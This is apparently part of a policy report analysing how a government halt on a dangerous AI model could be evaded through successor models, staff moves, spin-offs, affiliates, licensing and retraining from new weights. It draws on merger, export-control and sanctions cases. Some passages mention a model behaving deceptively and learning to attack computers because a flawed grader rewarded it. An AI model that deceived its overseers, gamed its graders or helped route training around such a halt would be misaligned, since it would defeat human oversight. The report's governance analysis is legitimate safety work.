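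The scheme in annawang's post instead compares each new model with the last one to complete its wait. The models at 104 and 108 are still exempt, but the one at 112 is 12 points above the reference and has to wait. Once any checkpoint passes the threshold, the rule covers its whole model family, so Alder couldn't use a slightly weaker checkpoint of the same model to avoid the wait. A minimum capability level exempts harmless models. A halt could use the same comparison to stop Alder from approaching the trigger through a series of models that each looked like a minor update.

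The exception for safety work is harder to keep narrow. Models that follow instructions more reliably are easier to control and also better at long tasks. Under Anthropic's test of purpose, a safety team at Alder could use M to help train such models on the first day of the wait. Dean and Larsen would count this as capabilities work. Their classification closes the loophole, but it could delay some of the research that the wait is meant to make time for.

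Lifland and colleagues suggest another approach in a separate proposal, which would reserve part of a company's computation for safety research and require the company to publish the code and outputs of that research, with limited exceptions. The company would then gain less from disguising capabilities work as safety work, because its competitors could use the results. In M's case, publication might work for methods of training honest models, but it would be a bad idea for research into M's hacking ability, because the outputs could include working attacks.

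How Alder should use M also depends on the reason for the halt. If M is dangerous because it is good at hacking, Alder can probably let it help with safety research under supervision. If M has behaved deceptively, the exception would let an untrustworthy model work on the alignment of its successors, so Alder should use M only as a subject of safety tests, as annawang's rule would require during the wait.

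### The successor and the M-designed model

A rule that treated any help from M as descent would, like the FTC's "in whole or in part", cover almost everything Alder builds, including relatives 6 and 7. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories as of May 2026, according to a Fudan University summary of the company's figures.

Covering only models that received a lot of help would require measuring that help, and different measures give very different answers. Lorica reports METR's estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of current progress, which is half of AI's share of the code.

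The 40% is very uncertain. METR's estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. If AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it accounts for between 7% and 52% of progress. Under a rule that covered models to which AI had contributed at least a quarter of the progress, the same evidence could therefore support either covering a model or leaving it out. Alder's task would be harder, because it would have to separate M's contribution from those of older models for each project.

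A halt can avoid most of this measurement by restricting M's work, as the waiting period does. Alder would stop using M for capabilities research until the halt ended, instead of for 60 or 90 days. A freeze set just below the trigger would do this without any definition of lineage. It would also keep Alder from substituting the sibling or the early checkpoint for M, if they tested above the line.

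This would do little to stop the successor. Alder's engineers could keep designing it using the previous model, and Gould and Bostock's estimate suggests that they would not be far behind. They could also start its 6×10²⁶ FLOP training run at once. To stop that run, the order would have to name it explicitly, as Anthropic did when it postponed the pretraining of its next model.

The ban would work better on the M-designed model if M had not yet designed it. If M had already designed it, an inspector could use the kind of log that Dean and Larsen describe to see which training jobs M had launched and which code it had written. The order could cover any model for which M had chosen the architecture, the training data or the reinforcement-learning tasks. A log can record these specific decisions, whereas a percentage of total progress is only an estimate. An engineer could still read M's design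 and retype it as their own, and only the transcripts of M's conversations would show where it came from.

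## Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff and the movement of teams between companies

Alder's logs would be little help if the engineers who built M resigned and started again at another company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a Californian start-up, without buying the company, and several large technology companies have since made similar deals. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Microsoft's deal and had to decide when a group of employees amounts to a business. An official who wanted a halt to cover the model Alder's former engineers built at their new company would face much the same question.

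### What Microsoft got and what Inflection kept

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. It trained its own language models and offered Pi, a free chatbot tuned for emotional intelligence. It raised $1.5 billion in less than two years, according to Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech*. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024).

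The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes four agreements that accompanied the job offers. Microsoft took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's existing intellectual property. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased Inflection's line of credit and agreed that some of the engineers it hired would support Inflection for a transition period.

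Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* gives the reported split as $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. Hu and Varghese's *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* reports that Inflection used the fee to pay some of its investors, who would get back 1.5 times their investment.

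Inflection kept its models but few of the researchers who had built them. It also kept Pi and Pi's users, and could still license its technology to anyone. It appointed a new chief executive the same day and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August it announced that it would limit free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its chips.

### When a team counts as a business

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. The law defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so a merger can happen even if no company changes hands. The CMA distinguishes an enterprise from "bare assets", such as equipment or workers that a buyer could have found separately on the open market. A buyer acquires an enterprise if the assets were already working together and this gives the buyer something extra, such as the ability to carry on the same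 activity.

Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that each employee had resigned and accepted a separate offer, that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted theirs, and that some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. Microsoft considered this ordinary hiring in a free labour market, and said it had bought the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit.

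The CMA looked at the result of the hiring rather than the contracts. Almost the whole team had moved, bringing established projects and shared ways of working, and could immediately continue developing consumer AI at Microsoft. AI technology becomes obsolete quickly without people to develop it, so the team was the core of the business. The separate job offers did not change this, especially as Microsoft made them only after securing the waiver. The CMA decided that the team and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without the licence.

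According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had not considered such a case in practice before. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2024), took a similar view to the CMA's and called the deal a de facto takeover. The law firm Noerr reports that the European Commission also regarded it as a concentration, the EU's term for a merger.

The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because it did not expect it to harm competition. Pi accounted for at most 5% of UK visits to chatbot websites and had struggled to keep its users. Competitors could easily copy its features if customers came to value them, and the business customers who had tried Inflection's models saw no particular advantage in them.

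A halt could use this two-step approach. An official would first decide whether a new company was continuing M's development, and then whether the continued work was dangerous. Former Alder staff who built a small model for summarising contracts might meet the first condition but not the second.

The CMA's procedure would be much too slow for a halt. Its decision came 169 days after Microsoft's announcement, and it had extended its deadline by about a month because the companies had not complied with its requests for information. The former Inflection team worked at Microsoft the whole time. Alder's former staff could finish a large training run in 169 days.

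### The deals that followed

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) calls these arrangements "reverse acquihires," in which a company gets a start-up's talent and technology without buying the start-up. Google made such a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, according to Alriyadh Daily.

In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for licensing rights and top staff from Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools. It hired the chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of others but took no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Most of Windsurf's 250 employees stayed behind. Another start-up, Cognition, then agreed to buy Windsurf's intellectual property and product and take on the remaining staff, according to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires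 Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. If Windsurf had been under a halt, an official would have had to track both its leading researchers at Google and its original code at Cognition.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A rule based on ownership might cover that deal, but it would not cover Google's deal with Windsurf, in which Google took no stake.

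Nvidia has made three such deals. In September 2025 it spent about $900 million to hire Enfabrica's chief executive and license the company's technology for connecting AI chips. In December it agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology, and hired Groq's founder and president. Groq continued under a new chief executive (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq*, 2025). Within 12 weeks, Nvidia announced a processor that used Groq's technology. Investors valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion in August 2026 (Dina, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, 2026).

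The third deal, also in August 2026, is the most relevant to a halt because it concerned the means of training models. Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside, a developer of coding models, $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Model Factory, the software Poolside uses to build its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and invested $1 billion in Poolside. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* reports that those employees had worked on Laguna, Poolside's open model. The three founders stayed, and Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition" and "not an acquihire".

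The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review. This may be hard to prove because antitrust law generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control (Stanciuc, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, 2026). An analyst at the investment firm Bernstein wrote that such a licence "may keep the fiction of competition alive" even as Groq's leaders leave (quoted in ComSoc Technology Blog, *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*, 2025).

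### People, licences and an empty company

Suppose most of M's developers move from Alder to a new company, Birch. In the CMA's terms, the enterprise would have moved with them, although Alder would still exist as a legal entity. If the halt binds only Alder, those developers can continue the same work at Birch without Alder breaching it.

What Birch can do next depends partly on its licence. If Birch licenses M's weights and trains them further, the result is another licensed copy. If it licenses only Alder's training code and reinforcement-learning tasks, it can build a new-weights model much like the successor Alder would have trained. News reports don't always make this difference clear, so an official would have to read the contract. For example, Dina describes the Poolside licence as covering software for building models, whereas 杨, in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*,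 describes it as a licence for the models.

The company left behind is also a problem. Alder would still hold M's weights after the developers left, but it would have fewer people to secure them and perhaps nobody who could explain the training logs to an inspector. Inflection needed its former engineers' help during the transition, and Alder might too. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators who wrote to Nvidia about the Groq deal, argue that a start-up's technology loses value to other licensees once its key staff leave, because it stops improving. That loss matters for competition, but it would not make M less dangerous.

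### A test for the ex-staff model

The CMA's reasoning suggests five factors for deciding whether Birch is continuing M's development. They should apply to the people who worked on M, not to Alder's whole workforce. Google hired only a small part of Windsurf's staff, but the hires included Windsurf's leaders. Suppose 60 of Alder's 1,000 employees did the main technical work on M. If Birch hired 40 of them, it would have two-thirds of the team but only 4% of Alder's workforce.

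The table compares Inflection with two invented cases. In the first, 40 of the 60 leave together and Birch takes a licence from Alder. In the second, three leave separately and later join Birch.

| Factor | Inflection | Forty leave together | Three leave separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and seniority | almost all staff, including two founders | two-thirds of M's team, including the heads of pretraining and reinforcement learning | 5% of M's team, no leaders |
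| Continuity of work | consumer AI, continued at Microsoft | a general model trained on the same hacking tasks | jobs on a model that Birch had already planned |
| Know-how | the team's shared knowledge and a broad licence | the team's shared knowledge and a licence to Alder's training code | what three people remember |
| Payment to the old company | about $650 million | $400 million, partly for a promise not to sue | none |
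| Timing | a waiver, then offers to all staff | all resign within two weeks of the halt | resignations spread over nine months |

The forty employees meet every condition, so the halt should cover Birch's model from the start of its training. The halt should not apply to the new employer of the three employees who changed jobs in the ordinary way.

The CMA weighs all the circumstances, and no single factor is decisive. This makes the test hard to evade, but a researcher thinking of leaving Alder couldn't predict the outcome. A halt could instead include a presumption that Birch's model is a relative of M if at least a third of M's team joins Birch within a year and Birch trains a model for similar abilities. Birch could rebut the presumption with evidence that its work was different. Payment and timing would then help an official judge whether the departures were coordinated. Neither would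 be enough alone, since many people might resign after a halt because their project had ended.

Counting departures over a year would stop the forty from avoiding the rule by resigning one at a time. The year should include some months before the trigger, because Alder's staff may see from early test results that a halt is coming. The threshold of a third is only an illustration, and companies could try to stay below any threshold. For example, two companies could each hire 19 of the 60, just under a third, and work together, so the rule should treat formal partners as one company.

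The test would also miss a small group with unusually important knowledge. One of the three might know the training method that gave M its hacking ability.

### The case against following people

Even a narrow version of this rule restrains people who have done nothing wrong. Much of a researcher's value to a new employer may be what they learned while building M. If Birch had already hired 19 of M's developers, it would have a strong reason to reject the twentieth, even if the intended job were harmless. Some researchers might stay at Alder against their will, including people who wanted to resign because they were worried about M. Others might leave before the tests of M were complete, when Alder most needed them.

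California has rejected most restraints of this kind since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that prevent someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, mainly for owners who sell their business. A voluntary halt would be especially weak because Alder could bind its staff only by contract, and a promise not to train similar models elsewhere would very probably be void. The section would not void a government order, which is not a contract, but a legislature that authorised one would be going against long-standing policy in the state where much of the industry works.

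The objection is decisive for the three researchers but weaker for the forty. A halt on Birch's model would still let the forty work at Birch, or anywhere else, on anything except continuing M, which is the same restriction they were under at Alder. It would be unreasonable to let a team escape the halt by moving together, with Alder's code and consent.

Several measures would restrain employees less. Trade-secret law already protects confidential code, data and methods, though not a person's general skill. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't bar somebody from a job merely because of what they know. The law's main weakness in a halt is that Alder could choose not to sue. Inflection waived its claims over the hiring for a reported $30 million, and Alder, forbidden to continue the work itself, would have good reason to sell a similar waiver.

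A ban on transfers would solve that problem because it would bind Alder. During the halt, Alder could not sell, license or give away M's weights, training code or reinforcement-learning tasks, or release its former staff from their confidentiality duties. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed Inflection's licence to avoid litigation over what its new employees knew. Without a licence or a waiver, Birch could hire all forty people, but it would face a legal risk if they reused Alder's confidential methods. The ban should also bind anyone who bought Alder's assets, as Cognition bought Windsurf's.

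Officials would still need to know when a team was moving, so a halt should require companies to notify them. US merger rules offer a partial model. Warren and Blumenthal cite a regulation under which officials disregard any device that companies use to avoid their obligations, and look at the substance of the deal. But that regulation depends on the companies' purpose, which is hard to prove. A halt could instead use a simple count of the staff who move. Alder would report any licence it proposed to grant, and any case in which five of M's 60 developers had joined the same company within a year. That company would then have to notify officials before starting a large training run, and wait perhaps 30 days for an answer.

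The three researchers would never trigger a report, while the forty would trigger one with the fifth resignation. The transfer ban and the duty to notify should therefore come first, and the continuity test should apply only to groups large enough to be reported. Birch could still train a dangerous model with help from three people from Alder, but a rule strict enough to prevent that would have to control where individual researchers work.

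## Export controls on Huawei and the use of spin-offs and affiliates

Alder could also put M's weights into a new company, sell them, or license them to an affiliate abroad. Its engineers would stay where they are, and somebody else would continue the training. The United States has faced similar manoeuvres for years in its export controls on the Chinese technology company Huawei.

### How Honor left Huawei

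In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. The listing and later controls cut Huawei off from some of the chips and Google software it needed for its phones. On 17 November 2020 Huawei announced that it was selling its cheaper phone brand, Honor, which shipped over 70 million phones a year, to a new company called Shenzhen Zhixin. Huawei (2020) promised to keep no shares and take no part in Honor's management or decisions. It said that more than 30 of Honor's agents and dealers had first proposed the sale, to save their own businesses.

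The purchase was less of a rescue by dealers than this suggests. *Huawei, HONOR, and China’s Evolving State Capitalist Tool Kit*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that two state-backed investors close to Shenzhen's city government had set up the buyer seven weeks earlier. Private investors and more state funds then joined. One state-owned firm held no more than 0.25% of each of three of the buyer's four investors but was the managing partner of two of them, which shows that a small stake can come with a lot of control. The reported price was about 100 billion yuan, or roughly $15 billion.

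Honor soon recovered most of what Huawei had lost. In January 2021 it launched its first phone since the sale and, according to the South China Morning Post, confirmed it was again working with Microsoft, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm and Micron. Google's apps returned that October with the Honor 50 series (Li, 2021, *Google Apps to Return to Honor Phones*). By the second quarter of 2024 Honor had replaced Apple as China's third-largest phone seller, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

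The export controls weakened Huawei, which gave up a large business, but they stopped keeping American chips out of that business within about two months of its sale. Whether they failed depends on which of these effects was the aim. A halt on M is meant to stop the training itself, so it fails if the training continues under another owner, however much the sale costs Alder.

### The dispute over Honor's independence

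George Zhao, who had run Honor inside Huawei, became chief executive of the new company. Chinese news reports said that other Huawei executives and engineers joined him. In August 2021, 14 Republican members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to put Honor on the Entity List too, calling the sale "export control evasion". Zhao replied that Honor no longer had any links with Huawei (Liao, 2021, *Honor CEO Responds to Risk of Chinese Phone Brand Being Added*).

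The Washington Post's *Former Huawei smartphone unit faces a blacklist* (2021) reported that staff at the Pentagon and the Energy Department wanted to blacklist Honor, while staff at the Commerce and State Departments did not. The disagreement went up to political appointees at the four agencies. By then ten months had passed since the sale, and Honor was already selling a 5G phone with a Qualcomm chip. A mid-October letter published by Senator Rubio's office (2021) complained that the Commerce Department had still not acted.

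The disagreement was partly about what kind of connection would justify listing Honor. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told the Post that Honor's past as a unit of a "well-investigated bad actor" was reason enough to list it. Other experts wanted evidence of a continuing link, such as Honor passing chips to Huawei or Huawei paying for Honor's purchases. The House Republicans relied on Honor's connection to the Chinese state, which would also have justified listing many companies that had never belonged to Huawei.

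For a phone maker, the experts who wanted evidence of a continuing link probably had the better argument. The risk was that Honor would divert chips to Huawei, and Huawei's past ownership of the brand didn't make the phones themselves dangerous. But M's dangerous ability is in its weights, so a buyer could train it further even if Alder had no contact with them after the sale. Origin is therefore very strong evidence against a copy of M, though it is weak evidence against a company that has left its parent.

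Corporate ties also weaken with time. 皂见 reported in *23方资本拼图的荣耀，讲不出一个统一的上市故事* (2026) that by August 2026 Honor had 23 shareholders, state-backed investors were still dominant, and both Zhao and a former vice-chairman had left. A regulator could reasonably have treated Honor as close to Huawei in 2020 and as a separate company six years later. However, an unmodified copy of M would be as capable six years after the sale as on the day it was sold.

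### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the Entity List, had long applied each listing only to the named company and anything not "legally distinct" from it. A listing covered a branch office under another name but not a separately incorporated subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, unless BIS listed the subsidiary as well. BIS admitted in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that this could let listed companies set up new foreign firms to get around the controls. It had kept publishing new rules to add such firms one at a time.

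The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions automatically to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. In the bureau's example, listed companies A and B own 35% and 15% of company C, so C is covered. If C owns 50% of company D, D is covered too, because the rule treats C as if it were listed. This holds even though A and B's combined indirect share of D is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

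The change also reverses who benefits when officials disagree. The agencies add a company to the list by majority vote, so a two-two split like the one over Honor leaves the company off the list. Under the new rule, an affiliate is covered from the start and has to ask for an exclusion. Granting one requires a unanimous vote to modify its owner's entry, so the same split would leave the affiliate restricted. A halt could also cover affiliates automatically, since Alder can create companies faster than officials can investigate them.

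The Affiliates Rule would still not have covered Honor, because the rule applies automatically to subsidiaries and Huawei kept no shares in the company. BIS treats a significant minority stake, shared board members or other signs of control as a red flag that an exporter must look into, and officials can also list a company individually.

The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the two countries' trade truce. A definition that a government can give up in unrelated negotiations is a poor basis for a safety measure. As with a computation threshold, a halt order should fix its definition of an affiliate on the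 day it begins and allow changes only on the basis of evidence about M.

### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

BIS took its threshold from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions. OFAC blocks the property of named people and companies, so Americans may not deal in it. A company is also blocked if a blocked person owns at least half of it. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests* (2014) added that the shares of several blocked owners count together, so a company is blocked if two blocked people own 25% each.

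OFAC has historically applied this test only to ownership, not to control. That makes the test predictable, but it also gives a blocked person an obvious way around it, which is to hold 49%. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, a law firm analysis, describes how OFAC has gone beyond the threshold in recent cases by asking whether a blocked person kept some interest in the property itself.

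The largest of these cases involved GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that managed an investment for the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov after OFAC blocked him in 2018. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC still fined GVA about $216 million in June 2025 because the firm's senior managers knew from their own dealings that Kerimov retained an interest in the shares. IPI Partners, a private equity firm that had similar legal advice and written assurances about its investor, settled for about $11.5 million.

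In March 2026 OFAC issued guidance on such sham transactions. Its warning signs include a transfer on terms that make no commercial sense, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, a needlessly complex structure, and a blocked person who stays involved in managing the property. The 50% threshold remains, but ownership below it no longer guarantees protection from sanctions.

### Alder keeps 49 percent

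Suppose Alder moves M into a new company, Cedar, a week after the halt begins. Alder keeps 49% of the shares and three investment funds buy 17% each. Under a supply contract, Alder provides all of Cedar's chips, can withdraw them on 30 days' notice, and has the right to use whatever Cedar trains. Alder also has an option to buy back the other 51% at a fixed price at any time in the next five years.

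A halt that covers Alder and any company it at least half owns would not cover Cedar, because Alder owns only 49% of it. Adding the three funds' shares to Alder's would not change this, because the funds are not under the halt. The halt would cover Cedar if the order also counted shares held by Alder's executives and one of them had bought 1%.

Alder's 49% stake understates its interest in Cedar, because Alder also has an option to buy the other 51%. Suppose M is worth $2 billion when Cedar receives it, so the option price for 51% is $1.02 billion. Cedar trains M further, and its value rises to $10 billion. Alder's own shares gain 0.49 × $8 billion = $3.92 billion. Alder can also pay $1.02 billion for a 51% stake now worth $5.1 billion, a gain of $4.08 billion. The two gains add up to $8 billion, the whole increase. The funds own most of Cedar but get none of the benefit from its training.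 They would probably accept such terms only if Alder was paying them in some other way.

A control test depends on whether Alder can decide what happens to M. It can, because it could end any training run by withdrawing the chips and could take Cedar back at any time. The date of the transfer and the odd price of the option also match OFAC's warning signs. An official would very likely conclude that Cedar was carrying on Alder's training.

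But Alder's lawyers could structure the deal so that Cedar bought its chips elsewhere, chose its own board and gave Alder an option only at the market price. An official might then find, perhaps correctly, that Alder did not control Cedar, even though Cedar would still be training M. The table compares four arrangements under four possible tests.

| Arrangement | Only what isn't legally distinct from Alder | At least 50% owned by Alder | Controlled by Alder | Any holder of M's weights |
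|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary trains M | missed | covered | covered | covered |
| Cedar, with the contract and option above | missed | missed | very likely covered | covered |
| Unconnected buyer owns and trains M | missed | missed | missed | covered |
| Alder's 60%-owned robotics firm, which has never had M | missed | covered | probably covered | not covered |

The last column is correct in every row, but a definition can't bind anyone by itself. An order must have legal force against the company that holds the weights, and courts have developed rules for when an order against one company binds another.

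### When a court order binds somebody else

Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction from a US federal court binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. It binds only those who have actual notice of the order. Cedar would fit the last group well if it knew about the halt, because Alder would be supplying the chips for training that Alder itself was forbidden to do.

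The rule protects outsiders who act for themselves. In *Alemite Manufacturing v. Staff* (1930), a court had barred a man from infringing a patent. One of his employees later left and infringed the patent in a business of his own. The appeals court refused to punish the former employee for breaching the injunction because he was no longer acting with or for the man it named. Alder's former staff could make the same argument about their new model.

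Lawyers often try to extend an order by addressing it to a company's "successors and assigns", meaning whoever takes over its business or receives its rights. The Supreme Court decided in *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945) that these words can't make an order binding on everyone who acquires the company's business or rights. A court still has to examine the relationship, for instance whether the new owner is being used to evade the order. The phrase is worth including in a halt because it warns buyers, but it won't settle hard cases.

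*Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973) is more useful against a genuine buyer. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, had ordered a soft-drinks company to reinstate a driver it had unlawfully dismissed and pay his lost wages. The company then sold the business to All American Beverages, which knew about the case and ran the business much as before. The Supreme Court held that the Board could order the buyer to reinstate the driver and make it jointly liable for his lost wages, although the buyer had done nothing wrong.

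The Court's reasons were practical. A buyer who knows about an order can negotiate a lower price or make the seller promise to cover the cost. The dismissed driver had no such protection, and only the new owner could give him his job back. The Board also had to give the buyer a hearing before holding it responsible. All of this carries over fairly well to a halt. A company that buys M knowing that Alder may not train it can pay less, and only that company can stop its own training runs.

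But *Golden State* concerned a whole business that continued under a new owner, and the Court relied heavily on the aims of labour law. A court might not extend the ruling to a buyer who took only a file of weights, because someone who buys assets does not normally take on the seller's obligations. A legislature could remove the doubt by providing that a halt binds every later holder of M's weights who has notice of it. These doctrines also apply only if there is an order. If Alder has only promised to halt, as developers do in their safety policies, the promise does not bind a buyer unless the contract of sale includes it.

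### Selling or licensing M

Huawei no longer had Honor after selling it, just as the seller of a bottling plant no longer has the plant, but Alder can sell M's weights and keep a copy. If it does, the halt must bind both Alder and the buyer. Even if Alder deletes its copy, it could buy the improved model back later, so the order should also stop Alder from reacquiring anything trained from M during the halt.

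Whether the halt binds the firm with the licensed copy, relative 4, may depend on when it took the licence. If it did so before M crossed the trigger, it knew of no order, and it trains the copy for its own purposes, so Rule 65 probably wouldn't bind it. It also isn't Alder's successor, since Alder is still in business and still has M. If Alder grants the licence after the halt begins and the licensee knows about the halt, the case for active concert is much stronger, because Alder would be giving the licensee what it needs to do the forbidden training.

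Alder could avoid the problem in the earlier case by including a clause in every licence requiring the licensee to stop training when a halt begins. The order would then require Alder to enforce the clause, so a court would only have to bind Alder. A licensee would want something in return, perhaps a refund for the months it couldn't train. Alder would have to offer much less for the clause before anyone expects a halt than after M has failed a test.

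The hardest case is a licence to a foreign affiliate. Suppose Alder licenses M to a company in Singapore that it wholly owns. A US court can order Alder to make the subsidiary stop the training run, and fine Alder if it doesn't. But the court may have no power over the subsidiary itself, which might have no American staff or property. If Alder owns only 49% and other shareholders control the board, Alder could truthfully tell the judge that it can't stop the run.

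Export controls work best before a model's weights leave the country. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 required a licence to send two models abroad, and a halt could require one for M. Once the weights are abroad, the government's main leverage is over chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a November rule that controls chips for data centres serving companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China and certain other countries. This headquarters test is simpler to apply than one that adds up ownership shares.

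The same rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, but it excludes qualifying customers whose ultimate parent is American, subject to reporting. The exclusion makes sense in a rule meant to prevent diversion to China, but in a halt it could favour the halted developer. Alder's wholly owned affiliate might qualify, while an independent Singaporean firm would need a licence. A halt would need its own chip restriction or a matching order from Singapore's government.

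### What broad tests cost

Broad affiliate tests, like broad definitions of lineage, lose precision. The robotics firm in the table has never had M, but it would have to stop its own training if the halt covered all of Alder's affiliates. Under a control test, officials can also mistake ordinary commercial dependence for control. Suppose 5,000 independent firms rent Alder's chips or build on its models, and five others are fronts for training M. If officials wrongly flag 2% of the independent firms, they flag 100. Even if they also find all five fronts, over 95% of the flagged firms are independent.

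Other companies do most of the checking. Before the Affiliates Rule, an exporter could compare a customer's name with a published list. Under the rule it must find out who owns the customer, and it is strictly liable for unlicensed exports, so an honest mistake is no defence. If it can't tell how much of the customer a listed company owns, it must find out, get a licence or find an exception before shipping. BIS expected only about 200 extra licence applications a year from its changes to the Entity List and its list of military customers. That figure leaves out most of the work, because exporters must also investigate all the customers for whom they turn out not to need a licence.

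A halt with the same duty would require every cloud company to investigate the owners of every customer that wanted to train a large model. Many would refuse small private firms whose ownership was hard to trace. OFAC's approach adds uncertainty, since GVA and IPI both had legal advice and still had to pay OFAC. Holding a firm liable despite legal advice is fair when it knows who is behind an investment, but a cloud company that has never met Alder's managers would not know who was behind Alder.

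Officials could keep the search small by tracking who has M's weights. Alder knows which companies it has given them to, so besides banning transfers, the order could require it to name every recipient under oath. Officials would publish the names, and chip suppliers and cloud companies would only have to check that list. The robotics firm would not be on it and could continue its work. Cedar would be listed even if Alder owned none of it. Officials could still use ownership and control to decide which companies to inspect for transfers that Alder had failed to report.

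## Restarting from new weights, and limits that do not depend on ancestry

Alder could lock M away, obey every rule about copies and affiliates, and train the successor from randomly initialized weights. A list of everyone who holds M's weights would not help, because the successor would contain none of those weights. This is the simplest way around a halt defined by descent, and Alder could do it alone.

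### What Alder keeps and what it pays for again

Alder would keep its filtered training data, its training code, and the reinforcement-learning environments and graders used to train M. Its staff would still know which learning rates and data mixtures worked and which experiments failed. Alder could also train on whatever M generated before the halt, such as practice problems and worked solutions, unless the order barred this. But it would lose the result of the computation, so it would have to repeat the 4×10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and the 1×10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, wait for the runs to finish, and test the new model.

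The data is probably the most valuable thing the developer would keep. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI researcher who had trained many models and noticed that, given enough size and training time, nearly all models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point. The researcher concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, while architecture and settings mostly affect how efficiently the model reaches that behaviour. This is one person's observation, from before reinforcement learning became as important as it is now, but it suggests that starting from new random weights would change little.

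The training environments can pass on bad behaviour as well as skill. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones helped cause some of its recent incidents. If M learned to attack nearby computers because a faulty grader rewarded it for doing so, a successor trained with the same grader may learn the same thing. Alder would have to find and repair the environment before a restart could help.

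### The price of a repeat after six months

Repeating M would cost less than the original did, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the saving at several times a year, possibly ten times or more. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a more specific figure of about 4.5 times a year, and somewhat under 3 for gains in pretraining alone. If the yearly factor is g, matching M after t years takes

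5×10²⁶ / gᵗ FLOP.

With g = 4.5 and t = 0.5, the divisor is √4.5 ≈ 2.1 and the repeat takes about 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of what M took.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Matching M after six months (FLOP) | Matching M after a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.9×10²⁶ | 1.7×10²⁶ |
| 4.5 times | 2.4×10²⁶ | 1.1×10²⁶ |
| 10 times | 1.6×10²⁶ | 5×10²⁵ |

These figures are rough, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Progress may also have sped up since 2025. If Alder's efficiency improved at twice the old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic's progress as a whole, six months would bring a year's gain at the old pace, and the repeat would take 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data, not new algorithms. If so, much of the saving would come from Alder's stored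 data, which a halt on M's weights doesn't cover.

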